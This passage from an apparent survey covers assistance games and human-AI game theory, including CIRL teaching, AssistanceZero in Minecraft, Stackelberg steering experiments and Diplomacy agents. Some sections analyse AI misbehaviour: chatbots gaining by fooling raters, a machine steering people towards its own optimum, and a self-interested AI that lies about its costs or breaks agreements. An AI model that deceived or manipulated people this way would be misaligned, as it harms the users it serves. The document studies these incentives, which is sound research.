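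In the example, the human makes two items while the AI watches, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A human working alone would make 2 paperclips if *θ* is above 1/2 and 2 staples if it is below. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this behaviour as demonstration by an expert. Making one of each is always worth 1, which is the highest available payoff only if *θ* is exactly 1/2.

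Suppose the AI expects an expert. If it sees 2 paperclips, it concludes that *θ* is between 1/2 and 1. It won't learn anything more before it acts, so it should make whatever is best for the average of that range, 3/4, which is 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it responds to 2 staples with 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that *θ* is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50 instead of 45.

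A human who foresees these responses can add up the reward from both rounds:

- 2 paperclips lead to 2*θ* + 90*θ* = 92*θ*.
- 2 staples lead to 2(1 − *θ*) + 90(1 − *θ*) = 92(1 − *θ*).
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.

Making one of each beats making 2 paperclips if 92*θ* < 51, or *θ* < 51/92 (about 0.554). It beats making 2 staples if 92(1 − *θ*) < 51, or *θ* > 41/92 (about 0.446). Between those values, the human should make one of each even though it isn't the best choice in isolation. If *θ* is 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of 2 staples lowers the first-round reward by 0.02. But the AI then makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples, which raises the second-round reward from 45.9 to 50.

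The human's new behaviour gives the AI no reason to change its responses. When the human chooses one of each, the AI can now infer that *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 1/2. Each player's strategy is therefore a best response to the other's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair of strategies as the best equilibrium of the game.

If an AI responds optimally to the expert's demonstration, the expert could still do better by changing strategy alone, so their pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. Every joint optimum of a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium, so this pair can't be a joint optimum either. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for working out what someone wants from their behaviour, usually assumes that the person acts like the expert. A person working with an AI that makes this assumption therefore has a reason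 to act differently.

The example proves that such games exist, but teaching adds little in it. Averaged over all values of *θ*, the expert and the AI earn 69, while the teaching human and the AI earn about 69.27. The average would be 69.28 if the AI knew *θ* from the start and 51.5 if it learned nothing. Ordinary demonstration therefore provides nearly all of the benefit of the AI learning *θ*, and teaching provides almost all of the rest.

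Teaching can matter more in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid before leaving it to act alone. The expert went straight to the more rewarding of two rewarding areas and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who chose the route partly to inform the robot visited both. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the informative route.

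### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic AIs

Researchers call a human *pedagogic* if the human chooses actions partly to inform the AI. An AI is *pragmatic* if it takes this into account when interpreting the human's actions, and *literal* if it interprets them as if the human were an expert working alone. The term *pragmatic* comes from the study of language, where a listener works out what a speaker means partly from what the speaker could have said instead.

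*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from cooking. A sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the AI can each add one ingredient or do nothing. The AI adds meat in the first round. If the human wants soup, they add tomatoes. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing, because bread goes into both recipes and adding it might leave the AI unsure which one they want. A pragmatic AI recognises that someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes, and each player adds bread in the next round to finish the sandwich.

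People don't choose this precisely, so *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard psychological model of noisy choice. The human chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the reward the pair can expect after *a*, and *β* measures how reliably the human picks the better option. If one action is certain to succeed (a reward of 1) and the other is certain to fail (a reward of 0), a human with *β* = 1 chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time, and a human with *β* = 5 does so more than 99 per cent of the time.

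In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2.5 | *β* = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, literal AI | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic AI | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching helps little if the human's choices are mostly noise, but a lot if they are fairly reliable. However, the comparison changes both players at once, so it can't show whether the improvement comes from the human's teaching or the AI's interpretation.

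### One planner for two players

In general, finding the best policies for two partners who know different things is one of the hardest planning problems in computer science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games are easier because *θ* is the only thing that the players don't both see. They imagine a coordinator who sees what the AI sees. In each round, the coordinator gives the human a rule that says what to do for every possible *θ*, and gives the AI an action. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker and *θ* is the only hidden fact, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It follows that the AI can play optimally without remembering the whole history, using only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each value of *θ*.

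The number of rules is still a problem. With three human actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and with three actions for the AI, the coordinator has 2,187 options in every round. Malik and colleagues avoid searching them all by planning backwards from the end of the game. At each step, the program has already computed how the AI would respond to each human action, so it can calculate the best action for a human who wants a given recipe and ignore all other rules. The coordinator then only has to compare the AI's three actions. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in a third of a second.

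Both methods still need the imaginary coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the optimal pair of policies does not solve the game, because using that pair requires the players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns *θ*. Developers can program the AI's policy but not the human's.

Without prior agreement, the players may follow different conventions. The paperclip game has a perverse equilibrium in which a human who wants staples makes paperclips and the AI, knowing this, makes 90 staples. The average payoff is 68.3, only about 1 less than under the natural convention. But if the human follows the natural convention and the AI follows the perverse one, the average is 24.8, less than half of what an AI that ignored the human would get. Fisac and colleagues make the same point about a human who presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object, where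 either pairing of buttons with objects works if both players use it.

### How much an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask how well the two players can do if they have to develop a convention as they go. In each of *T* rounds, the human sees a new preference *θ*ₜ and acts. The AI sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

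*α* × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

If *α* is 1, the players' target is to do as well as the best convention they could have used from the start. A smaller *α* makes the target easier. Even small games have a huge number of conventions. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

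The researchers give learning algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and achieve *α* = 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 per cent. Apart from logarithmic factors, total regret grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round from that 63 per cent target shrinks towards zero. The human's algorithm computes good policies for both players from past preferences, plays the human's policy and rarely changes it. The AI's algorithm keeps a separate record of what has worked after each human action, and adapts when the human changes policy. If the players agree on a code beforehand, so that the human can use a sequence of actions to signal which policy the AI should use next, regret grows only as fast as √*T*.

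They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The proof turns a known hard problem into an assistance game. The problem is to choose *k* sets from an overlapping collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. In the corresponding game, the human wants one particular element, the AI has to name a set that contains it, and the human can only send one of *k* signals. The AI can therefore use at most *k* different responses, so choosing the best responses is the same as choosing the best *k* sets.

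For the covering problem, repeatedly adding the set that covers the most new elements guarantees 63 per cent of the optimum. Each choice closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the optimum, so after *k* choices at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

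This limits what can be guaranteed, but many games are much easier. The paperclip game has three signals and three useful responses, and can be solved with a few lines of algebra. The positive result is also limited, because it requires the human to run one of the algorithms. It also assumes that the AI sees the reward after every round, which in practice would mean learning each time how satisfied the person was.

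### One round of reasoning

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games that needs no long learning process. The method takes the same steps as the paperclip example. It starts with a human who works alone, then finds the literal AI's response, the best behaviour for a human facing that AI, and the AI's best response to that human.

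They illustrate it with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the AI will each add one. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the AI initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20 per cent. The human wants that shape and puts a block at the side. A literal AI reasons that someone building the wide shape would always do this, while someone building the tall shape would do it half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises to

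0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The tall shape still looks more likely, so the AI puts its block on top and ruins the wide one. The human would also have ruined it by starting on top, so they cannot get the wide shape they want. The same happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below a third.

A pragmatic AI also considers what the human could have done instead. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done better to put their block on top, because then even a literal AI would be certain which shape they wanted. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape, whatever the AI initially believed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this AI corrigible because the human's action can always correct its belief. That is a narrower meaning than in the off-switch game, where the question is whether an AI will let a person turn it off.

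They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the joint optimum if each goal has actions that distinguish it from the others and signalling doesn't reduce the human's immediate payoff. The calculation takes no longer than planning would if the AI already knew the goal. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because three actions can't distinguish every *θ* from 0 to 1, and making one of each usually reduces the human's immediate payoff.

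The human's signal in the block game can also depend on a very small gain. If the literal AI hardly ever makes mistakes and starts out favouring the tall shape, it will finish that shape whichever block the human places first. Someone who wants the tall shape then gains almost nothing by starting on top. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, who acts on any gain, however small. Real people probably wouldn't, and the paper tests the method only by calculation.

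### People who do not teach

Pragmatic interpretation can backfire if the person isn't teaching. Suppose that people in the block game really do want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time. Each combination of human and AI then builds the right shape this often:

| | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal AI** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pragmatic AI** | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic AI fails with a non-teaching human who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. In this example, it does better than the literal AI only if more than half of the people it works with are teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic AI gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is wrong. The pragmatic AI does let people who understand the convention get either shape, but people who don't understand the convention are worse off.

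Malik and colleagues' planning method works for any human whose probability of choosing each action depends on that action's value, so the AI can plan for someone who makes mistakes. But those values include the AI's future responses, so the method still assumes the human anticipates how the AI will react.

Their simulations also measured each player's contribution by pairing four types of human with four types of AI in a kitchen with four recipes. Averaged over the AIs, pedagogic humans got the right meal 94 per cent of the time if they were perfectly rational and 91 per cent if they were noisy. Humans who acted as if alone got it 70 per cent of the time if rational and 41 per cent if noisy. The AI's assumptions mattered much less. Averaged over the humans, both pragmatic AIs succeeded 77 per cent of the time, and a literal AI that assumed perfect rationality succeeded 76 per cent of the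 time. Only a literal AI that expected mistakes did clearly worse, at 66 per cent. Most of the benefit in this kitchen came from the human's teaching. Even with rational humans who weren't teaching, the pragmatic AIs did about as well as the literal ones, so pragmatic interpretation did not hurt performance as it does in the blocks example.

It therefore matters whether people teach without being asked, but there is little evidence on this. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with a pragmatic AI and a literal one. The overall difference in success was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), though the pragmatic AI did significantly better in the hardest condition, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic AI. The researchers had told participants which AI expected to be taught, so the study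 can't show that people teach spontaneously. But many said they had behaved much the same with both. One said she had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either AI.

### Learning the human from data

Another option is to learn how people behave from recordings rather than assume it, as Carroll and colleagues did for *Overcooked*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building. The AI can't see the blueprint but can also place and break blocks. Both players gain 1 point for each correct action and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

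A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the AI's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search program uses those estimates to choose the AI's action. With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158.

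The simulated human has to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models, including these four:

| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.9 | 41% |
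| Imitates and plans ahead | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The models that maximise reward build too fast and predict people badly. Pure imitation predicts people well, but small errors accumulate and slow it down. Combining imitation with planning matches people most closely overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with that combination.

They then had each participant in a study build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and with an AI trained to imitate such an expert, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitating AI at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero broke the remaining misplaced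 blocks after they had broken one or two. The imitating AI was a fairly weak baseline because the only recordings of an expert assistant came from about nine sessions.

AssistanceZero finds the AI's best response to a fixed model of the human, rather than the joint optimum of the assistance game. If the recorded people did some teaching, the AI can learn to use it, but the method doesn't optimise how a person should teach. This makes it less dependent on prior coordination, but may also yield less reward than the joint optimum.

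Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards responses that people rate highly, so a chatbot can gain by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the chatbot gains nothing by fooling the human, because the reward depends on what the human actually wants. They propose having one language model play a person with an assigned task while another judges whether the chatbot has completed it. The chatbot would then be maximising the judge's verdict, so the method would depend on how accurate the judge is.

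These replies deal with people who choose badly or teach badly, but not with people who don't know what they want. In every experiment described here, the researchers supplied the goal, as a recipe or a blueprint, so there was a definite *θ* for the AI to discover. Outside the laboratory, someone may form a preference only after seeing what the AI suggests. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players have done. Without that restriction, the guarantee can fail. In a game with ten possible preferences and nine human actions, the best fixed convention in hindsight earns at least 0.9 per round. An adversary who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can limit the players to an average of 0.5, which is less than 63 per cent of that. This is a worst case, because real people's tastes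 don't shift in order to defeat their assistants.

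## Which outcome do a human and an AI reach when they want different things?

An AI in an assistance game has the same utility function as the human, but many machines' objectives only partly match their users'. For example, the designers of a powered exoskeleton might want it to save energy, while its wearer wants to walk without effort. Game theorists recognise several kinds of equilibrium for general-sum games like this one, and the behaviour predicted can be quite different depending on which kind is used.

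### What each side expects of the other

At a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's action as given, whereas in the other kinds of equilibrium at least one player anticipates how the other will react.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) chooses an action knowing that the other (the follower) will then make its best response. The leader usually does better than at a Nash equilibrium, because it can consider how the follower would respond to each action before choosing one.

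A conjecture is a player's belief about how much the other player's action would change if its own action changed. In a consistent-conjecture equilibrium, both players' conjectures are correct, and each player chooses its best action given its conjecture.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to anything the follower might do, instead of committing to an action. The follower then picks whatever is best for itself under that rule.

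An AI can achieve more by committing to a rule than by announcing an action. In the sharing game, it gains nothing by announcing an action first. But if the human chooses first and the AI has already committed to copying that choice, the human gets 2 by sharing and 1 by withholding. The human therefore shares, and both get 2.

But a self-interested AI could do better for itself by committing to share with a probability of 51 per cent if the human shares, and never if the human withholds. The human now expects 1.02 from sharing and 1 from withholding, so they still share. The AI expects 2.49, and the expected total is 3.51 instead of 4.

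### A cursor, a bar and a hidden machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether these concepts predict what people do. They ran three online experiments with 20 participants each. A participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number *h* between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost. That cost also depended on a second number, *m*, which a machine chose and the participant never saw. The two cost functions were

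*c*_H = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

*c*_M = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients so that each equilibrium would fall at a different point. The table gives the positions they calculated. It also gives the joint optimum and the costs at each position, which follow from the two formulas. Lower costs are better.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Total |
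|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.164 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| Stackelberg, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading (machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Joint optimum | 0.075 | 0.268 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

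In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a small step in the direction that lowered its own cost. For any given *h*, the machine's cost is lowest at *m* = *h*, so each step moved it towards the human's position:

new *m* = *m* − *α*(*m* − *h*).

The adaptation rate *α* sets the size of the step. At a rate of 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it copied the cursor almost instantly. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order.

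People settled near the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. In each case, their average position did not differ significantly from the predicted equilibrium (*P* = 0.20 and *P* = 0.49) but differed clearly from the other.

People ended up in different places because the machine's speed changes what the bar shows. If the machine stays at −0.2, moving the cursor shows the cost of each *h* for that one value of *m*, and the bar is smallest at *h* = −0.2. If the machine copies the cursor, the bar shows the cost of each *h* after the machine has reacted. That cost, 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, is lowest at *h* = 0.2, so people became leaders just by trying to shrink the bar.

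A fast machine lowers the human's predicted cost from 0.144 to 0.080, while the machine's own cost is 0.020 either way. The slowest condition tests only the human's half of the Nash prediction, because the researchers had already put the machine in its equilibrium position.

### Two machines that learn a rule

In the second experiment, the machine followed the rule *m* = *Lh* and tried to improve the slope *L*. It used each rule in two trials, adding a small constant to *m* in the second. It estimated how strongly the human reacted to it by comparing how far the human's position and its own moved between the trials. It then adopted the rule that would be best if this estimate held.

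Over ten rounds, the slopes of both players' responses approached the values that the consistent-conjecture equilibrium predicts. People's positions also moved toward their predicted values but stopped significantly short of them (*P* = 0.02).

This change helped the human but raised the machine's predicted cost from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine did worse by modelling its opponent than it had by copying the cursor. Each update was its best response to a fairly accurate estimate of how the human was reacting, but the human's reactions changed whenever the rule did, and the machine's calculation left this out.

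In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own costs, and adjusted the slope in the direction of the lower cost. Each comparison therefore included the effect of the human's response, even though the machine did not try to model the human.

A person facing the rule *m* = *Lh* has the smallest bar at

*h* = (22*L* − 10) / (35*L*² − 50*L* + 75).

The machine started with *L* = 1, which gives the Stackelberg position of 0.2. If *L* is 5/11, the numerator is zero, so the human's best position and the machine's are both 0. This is the machine's optimum, where its cost function is zero. Over ten rounds the machine lowered *L* towards 5/11, and people moved towards 0. They were still responding optimally, because any other position would have made the bar bigger under that rule.

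The machine needed a rule to achieve this. If it could only commit to a fixed position, its best choice would be −0.08, which would lower its cost from 0.020 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.016.

Chasnov and colleagues describe the machine as gaining at the human's expense, because the human's predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096 during the experiment. But the starting point is unusually good for the human. At the Nash equilibrium, where each player takes the other's action as given, the human's cost is 0.144, so both players do better under the machine's control than at the equilibrium.

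The evidence that people reached exactly the predicted point is weaker than the evidence that they moved towards it. Their final positions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the difference was close to significant (*P* = 0.07). The test also seems to have used about nine data points instead of 20. The reported effect size of 0.7 should equal the *t* value of 2.1 divided by the square root of the sample size, which gives a sample size of 9. A test that small can easily miss a real difference. The machine still steered people when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different starting rule, nine different target points and non-quadratic cost functions.

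### The lowest total cost

No machine in these experiments aimed for the joint optimum. To find it, add the two cost functions and set the derivatives with respect to *h* and *m* to zero:

3*h* − (4/3)*m* + 2/15 = 0

(22/15)*m* − (4/3)*h* − 22/75 = 0.

The solution is *h* = 22/295 and *m* = 79/295, or about 0.075 and 0.268. The total cost there is 0.062. This is 62 per cent lower than at the Nash equilibrium and 36 per cent lower than at the machine's optimum, which has the lowest total cost of the four equilibria.

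The joint optimum is not stable. If the human stays at 0.075, the machine can cut its cost from 0.021 to 0.003 by moving to 0.075 too. If the machine stays at 0.268, the human can cut theirs from 0.040 to 0.033 by moving to −0.044.

The Nash, Stackelberg and consistent-conjecture equilibria can be shown to be wasteful without adding the two players' costs together, because both players would have lower costs if *h* were 0.1 and *m* were 0.2. The human's cost would then be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010. In a supplement, Chasnov and colleagues use weighted sums of the costs to trace all the Pareto-efficient outcomes, and note that the machine's optimum is the only Pareto-efficient equilibrium reached in the experiments. They don't use any of these sums as the machine's objective.

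The scale of each cost function is arbitrary. Doubling all the machine's costs would leave every equilibrium unchanged but move the joint optimum to about (0.05, 0.17).

The machine had the same cost function in all three experiments, and the people had the same instructions, so only the machine's method of learning could have produced the different outcomes. A developer who specifies an AI's objective but not how it learns therefore leaves much of the outcome undetermined. None of the methods led to the joint optimum, because each used the human's behaviour only to reduce the machine's own cost.

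But a machine could use the steering method from the third experiment to minimise the total cost. If it followed the rule *m* = 0.614*h* + 0.222, the human's bar would be smallest at exactly the joint optimum, even though the human would still be looking after only themselves. The machine could in principle find this rule by trial and error, although it would have to measure the human's cost as well as its own. Nobody has tested this rule on people, and the joint optimum is farther from zero than any of the nine targets to which the researchers steered them.

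### What people see

A person can anticipate a machine's reaction only if something on the screen shows it. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied this with a similar game in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. In most versions, people could move the cursor in two dimensions. The researchers placed the Nash equilibrium at −0.25 in each dimension and the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.25. Thirty people played each version.

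One group saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. As in the earlier study, they ended up near the Nash equilibrium with a slow AI and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with a fast one. The AI started away from both equilibria except when its rate was zero, so the result at slow rates did not depend on the researchers starting it at its Nash position.

When the AI adapted at a medium rate, people settled near the middle of the screen, and the AI's cost was close to its minimum. The AI got this result without steering people, because its optimum happened to lie halfway between the two equilibria.

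The other group saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI stayed where it was. This information moved people towards the Nash equilibrium. The grid in effect showed them their best response to the AI's current action, but a fast AI would have changed its action by the time they got there. Faster adaptation also no longer lowered people's costs consistently, because costs rose at the medium rate.

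The two displays also differed in sampling rate, which may have affected the result. The software took 60 readings a second with the circle but 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per reading, as the published pseudocode suggests, it adapted less than half as fast in real time with the grid. A slower AI would move people towards the Nash equilibrium whichever display they saw.

### Simulated people who dislike losses

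In these games people minimised a cost they could see. When choices involve risk, people often depart from expected utility in ways prospect theory describes. They judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain, and overweight small probabilities.

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated "humans" of this kind playing against AIs that learned to maximise expected payoffs. No real people took part. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost every pairing ended in mutual defection, as standard theory predicts. In a repeated game of matching pennies, the equilibrium is to choose each side half the time. Some simulated humans chose one side 90 per cent of the time, yet the two players' rewards stayed roughly equal.

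In the stag hunt, most pairings reached the joint optimum. Pairs of AIs with no memory of earlier rounds were among the exceptions and settled on hunting hares.

One type of simulated human knew all the payoffs and chose its action assuming the opponent would adapt to it, like a Stackelberg leader. This worked well against opponents that learned. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 1. The learning opponents swerved, so the simulated human gained 1. But a Stackelberg outcome requires one player to follow, and when two of these simulated humans met, both tried to lead. Neither swerved, so they crashed every time and lost 10 each.

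Waldner and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how prospect-theory preferences affect who wins, and they don't claim that their model predicts how people behave. Several odd results depended on how they set the reference point or on which player was the AI.

### Alliances without words

With more than two players, an AI also has to work out whom to cooperate with. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers studied this problem using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and whoever controls a majority wins. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves, for instance by ordering a unit to support a neighbour's attack.

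If a game ends in a draw, a common scoring system divides the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of the squares for all players. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. As with the three bridges, the scores always add up to 1, so an AI can't choose between outcomes by maximising the total. But any two players can gain together at the others' expense, and a player who never finds an ally is at a disadvantage.

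*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games. On each turn, DORA considers a sample of plausible moves for every player, estimates how good the resulting positions would be, and calculates an approximate equilibrium. It then uses the results to improve its estimates. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the minimax guarantee applies.

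In the full game, a single DORA among six agents trained on human data did no better than average. With the roles reversed, a single agent trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA. Each type of agent did well among agents of the same type, which suggests that self-play had led DORA to an equilibrium very different from the one people play.

The obvious remedy is to start self-play from an agent that imitates people. This helped, but further training still pulled the agent away from human conventions, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their own agent, Diplodocus, keeps a link to human play throughout training. It builds on an earlier planning method called piKL, in which each player maximises

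*u*(*π*) − *λD*(*π*, *τ*).

Here *u*(*π*) is the expected score from strategy *π*, and *τ* is a strategy that imitates human players. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *π* departs from *τ*, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing. As planning continues, the probability of choosing a move *a* becomes proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the average score that the move is expected to bring.

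Suppose that people choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, but the rarer move would raise the score by 0.1. With *λ* = 1, the planner chooses the rarer move 11 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. With *λ* = 0.1 it does so 23 per cent of the time, and with *λ* = 0.01 nearly always. As *λ* falls, the planner therefore imitates people less and pursues the score more.

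Bakhtin and colleagues found that a range of values for *λ* worked better than any single value. When Diplodocus plans, it models the players as having various values of *λ*, some high, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from the others. It then chooses its own move with a low *λ*. Its play is therefore closer to a best response to human-like players than to pure imitation or an ordinary equilibrium.

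Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and all players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. On Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, they came first and third.

These results show that an agent can learn through self-play to do well among people if something keeps it close to human conventions. They don't show that Diplodocus was good for its allies, because it tried to maximise only its own score. The penalty makes it more predictable to people but gives no weight to their scores.

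In November 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full version of Diplomacy and negotiated with people in ordinary language. It combined a language model with human-regularised planning. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. It formed alliances with them to raise its own score.

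## What keeps both sides at the joint optimum when either could gain by leaving it?

Alliances in Diplomacy are not binding, and neither is a promise to share in the sharing game. If the human and the AI both keep their own goals, each must do at least as well under an agreement to share as it would without one, which economists call participation. The agreement must also ensure that neither side gains by lying or breaking it, which they call incentive compatibility. If the payoffs alone don't ensure that, the agreement needs enforcement from a court, a binding commitment or the prospect of future dealings.

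### The conditions in the sharing game

The disagreement point is what each player gets if there is no agreement. In the sharing game, both would withhold and get 1 each. Sharing gives each player 2, so it passes the participation test.

A joint optimum can also fail that test. Suppose the human's information is useless to the AI, so only the AI's sharing creates value. The total is then highest if the AI alone shares, which gives the human 3 and the AI 0. A self-interested AI would refuse unless the human paid it at least 1, and the human can pay up to 2 without ending up worse off. Any payment in that range makes both willing to take part, so choosing the exact amount requires a bargaining rule such as the Nash bargaining solution.

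Mutual sharing fails the second condition because either player gains by withholding. Lying also becomes a problem if one side has private information. Suppose sharing sometimes lowers the AI's payoff by 3 instead of 1, and only the AI knows when. In those cases, sharing would still raise the human's payoff by only 2, so the joint optimum excuses the AI from sharing. But even when sharing would lower its payoff by only 1, the AI gets 3 instead of 2 if it is excused while the human shares, so it would claim the larger loss every time.

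If the AI must pay the human 1.5 to be excused from sharing, it no longer gains by lying about the cost. When the cost is low, the AI gets 2 by sharing and 1.5 by lying. When the cost is high, it gets 1.5 by telling the truth and 0 by sharing. The human gets 1.5 whenever the AI is excused, more than the 1 they would get with no agreement.

The simplest form of enforcement is a fine. Withholding gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does, so any fine above 1 makes sharing the best response. If an inspector catches only a quarter of breaches, the fine has to be above 4. But a fine works only on an AI that has something to lose. One side's commitment can also be enough. As the last section showed, an AI that is bound to copy the human's choice gives the human a reason to share, provided the human believes the AI is bound.

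### Playing again tomorrow

Two players who expect to meet again can keep to the joint optimum without outside enforcement. Let *d* be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a payoff in the next round counts *d* times as much as the same payoff now. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there won't be a next round, or both.

Suppose that both players share until one of them withholds, and that from then on both withhold for ever. A player who always shares gets

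2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*).

A player who withholds now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + *d* + *d*² + … = 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

The agreement can hold if the total from sharing is at least as large as the total from withholding. Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. If *d* is 0.9, sharing is worth 20 and withholding 12. If *d* is 0.4, sharing is worth 3.33 and withholding 3.67, so the agreement breaks down.

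The threat is credible, because once both players are withholding, neither gains by sharing alone. It is also harsh, since one slip would end cooperation permanently. A gentler rule, tit-for-tat, starts by sharing and then copies the other player's previous move. A human who withholds once from a tit-for-tat AI and then shares again gets 3 and 0 over two rounds instead of 2 and 2. The human gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so the threshold for *d* is again 1/2.

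Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) credits Elinor Ostrom with showing that communication and repeated dealings in real communities favour people who reciprocate over those who only maximise their own payoff.
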